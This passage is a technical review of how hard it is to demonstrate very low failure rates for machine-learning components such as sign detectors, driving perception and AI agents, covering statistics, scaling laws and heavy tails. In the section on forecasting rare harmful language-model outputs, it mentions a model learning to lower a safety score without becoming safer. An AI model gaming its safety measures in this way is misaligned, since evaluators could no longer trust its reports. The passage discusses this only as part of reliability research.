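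Separate approaches can also be dependent. A network with fixed weights that misses a certain sign in ordinary daylight will probably miss it on every visit, so 15,000 approaches to the same 50 signs are weak evidence about the signs at other airports. To limit the share of signs that the network persistently misses, testers have to count distinct signs. In Pai's example, that share has to stay below about one in 6,700. Showing this would take about 20,000 different signs without a persistent miss, which may be more than a developer can find.

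Retraining also makes a low failure rate harder to demonstrate. When programmers change one function of a conventional program, they can often show which other functions are unaffected. Retraining a network can change any of its weights, and the new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled, so evidence from vehicles on the road applies only to the old version. A carmaker that releases a new version every three months would need almost 14,000 vehicles running continuously without a failure to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for each version. Developers can recover some of the evidence by running the new network on old recordings. This works for a detector but not for a driving system, because the system's decisions change what the camera records next.

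Recordings also lose value each time developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions have a failure probability exactly at the limit and fail on unrelated inputs, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test that allows no failures. The chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A developer who picks a version for release because it passed has learned almost nothing about it, and should test it again on data not used to choose it.

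### Wrong labels

A test also depends on every image being labeled correctly. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm picked out images whose labels conflicted with a model's confident predictions, and human reviewers then checked them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set, so a perfect classifier would show an error rate of roughly 6 percent on ImageNet.

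In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed by hand the errors that some of the best models still made on ImageNet and concluded that nearly half were not errors. At that level of accuracy, the test measured label quality about as much as model quality.

Testers could subtract the share of wrong labels from the measured failure rate, but to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ they would have to know that share to within about 10⁻⁴. A better method is to re-examine every image on which the model and the label disagree. With 30,000 images and 3 percent wrong labels, that means about 900 images, which a small team could check. This check misses any image on which the model and the label are wrong in the same way. If an annotator and the detector both overlooked a pedestrian in a dark corner, the test counts a dangerous failure as a success. To measure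 low rates, testers therefore need correct answers from a source other than people looking at the same images, such as a surveyed map of sign locations.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) divide a classifier's error into three parts. The first comes from imperfect training, and the second from the limits of the chosen network design. The third, the Bayes error, is the lowest error any classifier can achieve on the given data. It is above zero when, for example, an image has no single right label and two people label it differently.

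### Test images that are not a random sample

The 3/n rule requires test inputs that resemble a random sample of those the component receives in use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets almost never meet this condition and that making them larger does not help. Most developers choose a list of classes and collect pictures of each from search engines or with cameras, so nobody knows how likely any given scene was to be included. As evidence of the consequences, Goldman and Tsotsos cite classifiers trained on the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had built these by the original procedure.

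Their mathematical argument uses a formula from survey statistics. Let N be the number of all images the model could meet, n the number in the test set, σ² the variance of the model's correctness across all images, and r the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the model's being right about it. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy is

E[r²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

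A random sample has no systematic correlation of this kind. For other samples, r is unknown, and the only general guarantee for a set containing less than half of all images is that E[r²] is at most n/(N − n). With that value, n cancels out, so additional images do not tighten the bound. The expected squared error can be as large as σ², which is up to one quarter, and a bound that large is useless for estimating a number between 0 and 1. In a second calculation, Goldman and Tsotsos set E[r²] to 0.01, a correlation of about 0.1, and find that testers would have to sample half of all possible images to bring the typical error down to 5 percentage points, which means 5 × 10¹⁹ images if 10²⁰ are possible.

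The general bound is correct, but it describes the worst possible collector, such as one who picks only images that the model gets right. The second calculation does not support the conclusion that testers need half of all images, because it keeps the correlation r at 0.1 regardless of the size of the test set. Under the paper's own limit, r must shrink as the sampled share does. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, r cannot exceed about 3 × 10⁻⁶. An r of 0.1 would imply an error of about 16,000 in an accuracy that lies between 0 and 1.

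A simpler example describes the danger better. Suppose that images the model gets wrong are half as likely as other images to enter the test set. A true failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ then appears as 10⁻⁴, whether the set contains 100,000 images or a billion. Goldman and Tsotsos are therefore right that a larger test set does not remove the bias. But the bias only scales the measured failure rate, so a developer who could show that difficult images are under-represented by no more than a factor of ten could compensate by making the maximum failure rate allowed in the test ten times lower. This correction does not work for scenes that had no chance of entering the set, such as a kind of accident that nobody photographs.

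The paper also acknowledges that a random sample gives accurate results and that testers can sometimes get one. Its example is a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, the collection serves as a random sample for that hospital, though not for others. Similarly, an airline could record every approach to a sign on its own routes. The paper's claim that nobody will ever have enough images is therefore too strong for a narrow operational design domain with complete recordings, but much more convincing for a car that people may drive anywhere.

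### Weighting failures by how often each situation occurs

To get below 3/n, testers need information beyond the number of passed tests. One source is the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Pai defines failure probability as a sum of errors, each weighted by the probability of its input, and Bensalem and colleagues equate such a sum with the failure probability per demand in IEC 61508. Testers can therefore measure failures separately in each situation and combine the results.

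Suppose a detector misses one sign in 100 when the sun is low and one in 100,000 otherwise. If 2 percent of approaches happen in low sun, the overall failure probability is 0.02 × 10⁻² + 0.98 × 10⁻⁵, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. In a random sample of 15,000 approaches, only about 300 would have low sun. Testers who know how often low sun occurs can collect thousands of low-sun approaches on purpose and correct for their true frequency. They can also recalculate the overall failure probability for an airport with different light without repeating the tests.

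In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to much smaller regions. They divide the inputs into regions small enough that all inputs in a region should have the same correct label. For each region, they estimate the share of inputs that the network misclassifies and weight it by the probability that an input in operation falls in that region. The sum over all regions is the probability of misclassification for a random input. Earlier robustness checks usually tested only whether the network misclassified any input near a given image. Dong and colleagues argue that this is a poor basis for a failure rate, because almost every network misclassifies some input near some image. They tried their method on benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles.

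The gain depends on knowing the profile, and the 3/n rule limits that knowledge as well. If a detector always fails in some condition, that condition alone pushes the failure rate above a limit of 10⁻⁷ when it occurs more than once in ten million demands. Showing that the condition is rarer than that takes 30 million field recordings in which it never appears. These recordings take less work than tests because nobody has to label every object, but somebody has to know which condition to look for. With images, no dataset can fill all the small regions, so most of the total depends on the assumption that the network behaves similarly in the gaps between known images.

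### Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator lets testers look for failures instead of waiting for them. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for estimating small failure probabilities in stages. The method needs a score for how close each simulated run came to failure, such as a rocket's distance from the centre of its landing pad. It starts with ordinary random conditions, keeps and varies those that came closest to failure, and repeats this until failures are common. At each stage, it estimates how much rarer the new set of conditions is than the previous one, then multiplies these ratios to get the failure probability. Five stages with a ratio of one in ten, none of them hard to measure, give a probability of 10⁻⁵.

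Two additions make the search more efficient. The algorithm uses the gradient of the score to find changes in the conditions that bring the system closer to failure, and a neural network reshapes successive sets of conditions so that they overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate. In the rocket experiment, the conditions were gusts of wind described by 100 numbers, and one design missed the pad with a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. With the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 per experiment, the typical error of the estimate was about 10 percent for neural bridge sampling and 105 percent for plain random sampling. Plain sampling would have needed about 100 times as many simulations to reach that accuracy.

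Other experiments showed smaller gains. For two networks that drive a simulated racing car, neural bridge sampling did as well as plain sampling with about eight and five times as many runs. For a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill, the gain was only 2.5 times, and an older technique that also works in stages did worse than plain sampling. According to the paper's analysis, the advantage grows as failures become rarer, roughly as 1/(p · ln² p). If this holds, the gain at 10⁻⁹ would be about 3,000 times the gain at 10⁻⁵, so computing time need not prevent testers from measuring very low rates in simulation.

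However, the method assumes that testers know the true distribution of conditions. If the wind model omits a kind of gust that causes a crash on one landing in 10,000, the estimated failure rate will be too low by 10⁻⁴, no matter how precise the sampling is. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between simulated and real conditions could lead to overconfidence, and their hill task illustrates this. Other researchers had formally proved that the network controlling the car would succeed from every starting position if the car began at rest, but it failed with a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ when the car started with a small random speed. For a camera-based detector, the simulator would also have to produce images on which the network makes the same errors as on real ones.

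### Combining tests with prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini's observer started without an opinion, but engineers usually have reasons to expect a component to be reliable. Bayesian inference combines such expectations with test results. It ordinarily requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. Assessors who choose different priors may reach different conclusions. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor specifies only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

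In the simplest version, the assessor believes with probability q that the failure probability is no higher than a design goal g, and wants to show that it is below a limit p, which is less strict than g. In the least favourable case, a good component fails with probability g exactly and a bad one with a probability just above p. After n failure-free demands, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the limit is then

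q(1 − g)ⁿ / [q(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a failure limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand and a design goal of 10⁻⁵, an assessor who is initially 90 percent sure that the component meets the goal needs about 8,300 failure-free demands to reach 95 percent confidence in the limit, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. An assessor who is 50 percent sure needs about 33,000, and one who is 10 percent sure needs 57,000. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same 90 percent belief reduces the required failure-free testing from three billion hours to 830 million, or about 95,000 years on one machine.

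A strong prior belief thus reduces the testing needed by a factor of about four, and an assessor who started out 95 percent confident would need no test. The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior evidence, which is hard to supply for learned components. Dong and colleagues note that their group's earlier Bayesian work on self-driving cars did not discuss where the prior knowledge should come from, and they offer their estimates by region as a source. For conventional software, assessors sometimes argue that a program may contain no faults, in which case its failure probability is zero. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument can be made for machine learning, because failures of learned models are too easy to find.

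### Extrapolating from near misses

A passed test can still show how close the component came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to predict failures that do not appear in a test. A language model draws its answers at random, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. The paper takes the ten queries with the highest probabilities in a test set, converts each probability P to a score, −log(−log P), and plots the score against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

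They tested the method on models from Anthropic with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability of harm among 10,000 to 90,000 further queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 percent of the time. They also forecast how often queries would exceed a given probability of harm when hardly any test queries had exceeded it. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, which shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

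*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes three sources of error in such forecasts. The few highest test scores vary by chance, and the line may bend beyond the range of the test. The forecast can also be far too low if operation contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that a dataset marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

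Better curve fitting cannot make up for missing kinds of input. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast from the common inputs can succeed. They instead retrain the model so that its scores follow the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

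This training needs many examples of the rare inputs, so it does not help with hazards nobody has thought of. The authors also warn that a model trained against a score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The extrapolations in both papers are short compared with what safety targets require. In the password game and the maze, the forecasts covered about 20 times as many inputs as the test set, and those by Jones and colleagues covered up to about 1,000 times as many. A developer who has tested 30,000 demands and wants to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would have to extend the line by a factor of about 30,000 beyond the data, and could not check whether it stays straight.

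## What more data and larger models achieve

When a detector misses too many signs, developers usually start by collecting more training data or training a larger network. Both measures work up to a point. The National Academies report that deep learning reduced the error rate on ImageNet from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. To judge whether these measures can reach a safety target, an engineer needs to know how much more data each further reduction takes. The engineer can estimate this from a learning curve, which plots a model's error against the amount of training data.

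### How error falls with data

The usual formula for a learning curve, given in the first section, is e(n) = a + b · n⁻ᶜ, where n is the number of training examples, a is the floor and c is the exponent. If the floor is zero, reducing the error by a factor of k takes k^(1/c) times as much data. A thousandfold reduction therefore takes a million times as much data if c is 0.5, and ten billion times as much if c is 0.3. If the floor is above zero, it takes even more.

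Theorists had derived exponents of 0.5 or 1 for idealised problems. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the exponents on real problems. They shuffled each training set and took subsets of it, each about twice as large as the last. For each subset they searched for the model size that fitted best, then scored all the models on the same validation images, sentences or recordings. On a graph of error against training-set size with logarithmic axes, a curve without a floor is a straight line whose slope, −c, gives the exponent.

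| Task and measure | Exponent c | Data for a tenfold reduction | Data for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised theory | 0.5 | 100 times | 10⁶ times |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 110 times | 1.4 × 10⁶ times |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 1,700 times | 5 × 10⁹ times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | 2,200 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Translation, wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 6 × 10⁷ times | 3 × 10²³ times |

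Better network designs lowered the error curves in these experiments but did not make them steeper. At an exponent of 0.3, a design that halves the error reduces it as much as ten times the data would, but halving it again takes a tenfold increase in data or another such design.

The two ImageNet rows show that the amount of data needed depends heavily on which errors are counted. The largest of Tan and Le's models had a top-5 error of 3.0 percent and a top-1 error of 15.7 percent after training on about 1.3 million images. If the exponents in the table hold for that model, a top-5 error of 10⁻⁴ would take about 150 billion images, and a top-1 error of 10⁻⁴ about 3 × 10¹⁶. Neither is a measure of dangerous errors, whose exponent could be higher or lower than both. To forecast how fast a pedestrian detector's dangerous misses will fall, a developer has to plot a curve for those misses.

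### Why a floor is hard to tell from a slow decline

These forecasts extend the curves far beyond the measured data. In the ImageNet experiment, models trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did little better than guessing, and the largest subset had 800 images per class. The straight part of the line therefore covers a 32-fold increase in data, while the forecast for top-5 error extends it by a factor of more than 100,000.

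Over a 32-fold range of n, an error curve with a floor can look almost the same as one without. The table compares error = 10% · n⁻⁰·³, which falls toward zero, with error = 1% + 9.15% · n⁻⁰·³⁶⁵, which never falls below 1 percent.

| Data, as a multiple of the smallest set | Error without a floor | Error with a floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
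| 32 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 0.16% | 1.06% |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 1.00% |

One curve eventually reaches an error rate of 10⁻⁴ and the other never falls below 10⁻², but they differ by no more than 0.15 percentage points up to 32 times the data. With 10,000 test images, chance alone shifts a measured error rate by 0.2 to 0.3 points, and repeated training runs add further variation. A developer could not tell from such measurements which curve applies. A floor of 10⁻⁴ would be even harder to detect. When the total error is 3.5 percent, just reducing the random variation to the size of that floor takes more than three million test images.

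The example also shows that overlooking a floor makes the fitted exponent too small. The second curve approaches its floor with an exponent of 0.365, but fitting a straight line to it would give about 0.3. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) reports the same effect in a simplified problem where the lowest possible error is known. Plotting the total error gave smaller exponents than plotting the error above the floor. This may be one reason why top-1 error on ImageNet falls more slowly than top-5 error. Many photographs show several objects, and a model that names the wrong one first makes a top-1 error, but not a top-5 error if the labelled object is among its first five guesses.

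Error can also level off for reasons that a developer can fix. When Hestness and colleagues trained speech recognition models of fixed size, one with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio. A model with 6 million parameters kept improving until about 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. In the language experiments, the error of large models rose above the straight line until the researchers adjusted the training settings. They reached an irreducible floor only in toy problems, but they expected most real applications to have one.

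*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the training procedure may stop the improvement. In its experiments, one network supplied the labels and another learned from them, so every input had an exact answer. The error still levelled off as the data grew, which the paper attributes to a deficiency in learning. A developer would therefore have to try a larger model, different training settings and corrected labels before blaming a plateau on missing information in the images.

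Some forecasts leave out the error floor. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the standard relation as a pure power law and uses such relations to estimate how much more data a driving model needs to reach a target. A pure power law gives a finite amount of data for every target, even one that the sensors make impossible. The estimates are useful for planning the next tenfold increase in data, when the floor still matters little, but they are unreliable for a target a thousand times lower.

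### Scaling perception for self-driving cars

The largest study of driving perception so far is *STELLAR*, from the driverless-taxi operator Waymo. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with up to 483 million parameters to detect objects from lidar (laser ranging), radar and camera data. The 50 million training examples came from Waymo's logs of 169,000 hours of driving in more than ten American cities. Larger models and more data reduced the loss, the quantity that training minimises, in every comparison. The best model beat earlier ones on Waymo's public benchmark.

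But the gains shrank as the models and the dataset grew, and they shrank faster than in the straight-line trends known from language models. Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the data. An earlier model had labelled most of it automatically, so the labels contained that model's mistakes, and much of the driving was similar. They did not test either explanation. Better labels would lower the level at which the curve flattens out if the automatic labels are the cause. If the cause is repetition, the curve is still falling slowly, and more varied data would make it fall faster.

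The benchmark scores detectors from 0 to 100, with deductions for missed objects, false detections and wrong headings. The score rose from 47.8 for a model with 25 million parameters to 71.5 for one with 96 million and 78.3 for the largest, all without an intermediate training stage on human-labelled data. The first increase in size removed 45 percent of the shortfall from a perfect score, and the second removed 24 percent of the remaining shortfall. On a separate test of rare and difficult cases, the largest model made 25 percent fewer errors than the one with 96 million parameters.

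This last result is evidence that scaling also helps with less common objects. But a fivefold increase in model size reduced errors by only 25 percent. If the same relation continued, a tenfold reduction would require a model about 400,000 times larger. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and developers could add more data at the same time. Still, an improvement of this size is typical of scaling, and safety targets often require a reduction by a factor of 100 or more.

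Choosing data carefully can help more than collecting more of the same. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding randomly chosen ones. Developers who deliberately collect training examples of a known rare condition may improve a model much faster than the learning curve for random data predicts.

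### Inputs that do not determine the answer

One explanation for a floor on the error rate is that the inputs lack information needed to determine the correct answer. This missing information sets the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. For a single input, the Bayes error is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. The overall Bayes error is the average over all inputs.

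For example, suppose that one night-time image in 1,000 shows only a dark patch, and that in a tenth of these images the patch is a person. The most accurate classifier answers "no person" for all of them, and so misses a person in one image out of 10,000. If a developer sets the classifier to answer "person" for all of them instead, it misses none of these people but raises a false alarm in nine images out of 10,000. The total error rate cannot fall below one in 10,000, but the rate of missed people can if the system can tolerate the false alarms. A car that brakes hard for every dark patch may cause other kinds of accidents.

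Researchers can estimate the Bayes error in several ways, but none is precise enough for low rates. The error rate of the best existing model on correctly labelled data is an upper limit. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with unlimited data, a rule that gives each input the label of the most similar known example has an error rate at most twice the Bayes error. Half of this rule's error rate is therefore a lower limit, but only with a good measure of similarity and far more images than anyone has.

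Another way to estimate the Bayes error is to have several people label each image and count how often they disagree. This overestimates the error where people are careless or where a network can use traces too faint for the human eye, and underestimates it where all the annotators make the same wrong guess. Fitting a learning curve with a floor has the problem shown in the table above. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) calculated how much data various applications would need to reach their targets, using earlier studies and expert opinion to estimate the irreducible error.

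The Bayes error depends on the input, so a different sensor can lower it. A thermal camera may show a person where an ordinary camera records a dark patch. If it does so in 99 percent of those cases, the floor in the example falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. A sequence of images can also help, for example when a person steps out from behind a parked van. But no sensor helps if the label is a matter of opinion, such as whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, or if the answer depends on a future event, such as whether a child at the kerb will run into the road.

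In Waymo's experiments, extra sensors made little difference on average. A model scored 74.9 with lidar alone, 75.7 with the camera added, and 76.1 with a map built from earlier drives added as well. The gain should have been larger if most errors came from missing information that the camera or map supplied. The result fits the view that most remaining errors at this level are failures to use information the sensors already provide. Ambiguity could still matter at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, because an average score out of 100 hardly changes when a second sensor resolves one case in 10,000.

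### Rare and unfamiliar situations

The other main explanation is that some situations are too rare to appear in the training data. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, calls this problem the heavy tail ceiling. A distribution has a heavy tail if there are so many kinds of rare event that together they make up a substantial share of all events. In his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warns that simply driving, waiting for failures and fixing them may not work if the distribution has a heavy tail.

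*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, shows that test driving helps much less when dangerous surprises come in many rare types. It compares two cars that each meet a surprise once in a million miles. Each car drives a billion test miles and meets about 1,000 surprises. The first car's surprises come in only 100 types, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The test reveals each type about ten times, and once the developers have fixed them all, the car is nearly free of surprises. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, and the test reveals about 1,000 of these types. After the developers fix those, about 99,000 types remain, and the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

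The comparison assumes that each fix removes only one type of surprise, but a network can also improve on situations similar to those it was trained on. Even if each fix also removed nine similar types, the second car would still encounter a surprise every 1.1 million miles.

Developers can find out from a test log which of the two cars theirs resembles. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before is

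(number of types seen exactly once) / n

where n is the number of observations. To see why it works, remove one observation at random from the log. Its type is new to the rest of the log only if it occurred exactly once, and the chance of picking such an observation is the number of types seen once divided by n.

Over a billion miles, about 990 types of surprise appear exactly once in the second car's log. The estimated rate of new types of surprise is therefore 990 per billion miles, or one in 1.01 million miles, which matches the true rate after all the fixes. The first car's log will almost certainly contain no type that appears only once, and that car's true remaining rate is about one surprise in 22 billion miles.

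The estimate also applies to ordinary scenes. If 60 of 30,000 recorded approaches to a sign belong to types seen only once, about 0.2 percent of future approaches will be of a new type. A detector that misses the sign in a tenth of those approaches would use up the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in Pai's taxiing example, even if it made no mistakes in familiar conditions.

The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide scenes into types. Nearly every scene is new if they treat each combination of weather, light and traffic as a separate type, but none is if they distinguish only day from night. The estimate also assumes that future observations come from the same distribution as the log. Even if no type appears exactly once in the log, new types may still turn up, because a type with a probability below 3/n could easily be absent from it.

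### Whether the heavy tail causes a floor

A heavy tail leads to a slow decline because more driving keeps revealing new types. Let the probability of the i-th most common type be proportional to i⁻ˢ, where s is greater than 1 and a smaller s means a heavier tail. After n examples, a learner that only memorises what it has seen will have met most types with a probability above 1/n. The total probability of the others falls roughly as n^(−(s − 1)/s), so the exponent of the learning curve is 0.5 for s = 2 and 0.2 for s = 1.25. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a toy model that can produce power-law curves with any exponent, which shows that simple assumptions are enough to explain slow learning.

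Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that error actually falls more slowly with data than it does for the memorising learner. In their model, 90 percent of the training examples are common situations with two equally good answers, and the data record one of them at random. The rest are rare situations with one right answer each. Every common example pushes the network's weights in a random direction, and these pushes overwhelm the effect of the rare examples. A situation with probability p then takes on the order of 1/p² examples to learn instead of 1/p. This halves the memorising learner's exponents, to 0.25 for s = 2 and 0.1 for s = 1.25. At an exponent of 0.1, a hundredfold reduction in error would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

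The argument probably applies more to choosing a manoeuvre than to detecting a pedestrian. A driver can often go left or right around an obstacle, but whether a person is on the road usually has only one correct answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also analyse a network with a single hidden layer and only conjecture that deeper networks would do worse. They take the exponent of less than 0.1 from the Chinchilla study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), but that study's formula has an exponent of about 0.28 for data, plus a separate error floor. At 0.28, reducing the error above that floor a hundredfold takes about 14 million times the data, which is still impractical but far less than 10²⁰ times. Both men lead Mobileye, a company that sells an alternative to learning the whole driving task from examples, and their article ends with a link to it.

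If the world keeps producing new situations, a heavy tail can set a lower limit on the failure rate. Each new kind of vehicle or roadworks that a detector gets wrong causes at least one error before anyone can correct it. The failure rate therefore cannot fall below the rate at which such cases first appear, however quickly the developers respond. Dietterich (2025) stresses this kind of novelty in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, pointing out that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a system operates mostly on inputs that the data cover poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions won easily.

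Dietterich proposes that developers search for hazardous situations in simulation and train on them, regardless of how often they occur. He cites AdvSim, a method that alters the movements of other vehicles in recorded scenes to make a driving system fail. The altered scenes produced 376 percent more collisions than the originals. After retraining on them, the system still collided in 17.7 percent of cases, so one round of retraining on known hazards did not remove them. This figure is not an accident rate, because the scenes are much harder than normal driving. Dietterich leaves open how much additional rounds would help. He also expects new hazards to appear throughout a system's life and concludes that its design is never finished.

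A situation that arises once in ten million hours of driving has a less than 2 percent chance of appearing in the 169,000 hours of Waymo's dataset. Yet if a detector always fails dangerously in that situation, this alone brings it to the maximum rate that aviation allows for a hazardous failure. The detector can avoid the failure only if it generalises correctly from other situations or if somebody anticipated this one.

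In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman now doubts that self-driving companies will solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future. One reason is that many difficult situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, and the combinations are practically endless. Another is that retraining sometimes fails to correct a known error. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Companies instead rely on remote staff to help when a car's confidence is low.

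Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that if a car with no equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met one. This weakens his explanation, because no failure could count as evidence against the heavy tail. The school buses are also a poor example of a heavy tail, since they are common and the company knew about the errors. To test the explanation, a developer would have to sort failures into types before looking at the training data, then count how many types occur only once. If a few types account for most failures, the difficulty lies in fixing them, and collecting more miles will not help much.

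### Rising capability and the reliability of general-purpose models

One could object that machine-learning models have continued to improve despite frequent predictions of limits. The best-known recent evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80 percent horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

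Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent thus makes the tasks a model can complete at least five times shorter. METR fits such results with a logistic curve in which the odds of failure grow as a power of task length. The 50 and 80 percent horizons imply an exponent of about 0.84. Extending the curve to stricter requirements gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | Failure probability | Task length |
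|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.2 | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 10⁻² | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 16 seconds |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁴ | 1 second |

Only the first two rows are measurements. The shape of the curve at high success rates is a guess, so the table does not show that the model can be trusted for exactly one second. The true failure probability for short tasks could be much lower, or it could level off at some value, for example if the model misreads one instruction in 500 however short the task is.

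The same curve can support a more optimistic forecast. If its shape stays the same as the horizons double, each doubling reduces the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by a factor of 1.8. Going from 20 percent failures to 10⁻⁴ on three-hour tasks would then take about 13 doublings, or four and a half years at three doublings a year. This is much faster than the learning curves for perception suggest, partly because the horizons reflect every kind of progress, including new training methods and more computing power. But the forecast assumes that the failure rate does not level off before reaching 10⁻⁴, and measurements at 50 and 80 percent success cannot show whether it does. Even if a system completed a suite of 300 tasks without a failure, the 3/n rule would limit its failure probability only to 1 percent.

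An average success rate does not show how failures are distributed. An agent with an 80 percent success rate may fail one attempt in five on every task, or it may always succeed on four tasks out of five and always fail on the fifth. In the first case, the agent has a 17 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task, but checking and repeating attempts could make it much more reliable. In the second case, repeating attempts does not help, just as more images of the same sign do not help a detector that persistently misses it.

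*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable, so developers have to measure capability and reliability separately. Drawing on practice in safety-critical engineering, it assesses whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions, whether its performance degrades gradually or abruptly when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how serious its failures are. If each test were a task that takes a skilled person three hours, the 30,000 failure-free tests needed for a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁴ would amount to about ten years of that person working day and night.

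## Robustness training

A detector that finds a sign in a clear image may miss it when rain, sensor noise or deliberate tampering changes the image slightly. Ordinary training data contain few such images, so robustness training adds them. On the standard tests, the best models make about two to seven times fewer errors on disturbed images than ordinary models do. However, most of these tests check whether a harmful disturbance exists, not how often one occurs in operation.

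### What each method optimises

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that any small change to each image can cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and δ the change to the image. δ may change each brightness value by at most ε. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps, which people often do not notice.

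Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the following training step:

1. The attack starts from a small random change to the image. A brightness value of 100, for example, might become 103.
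2. It calculates for every value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
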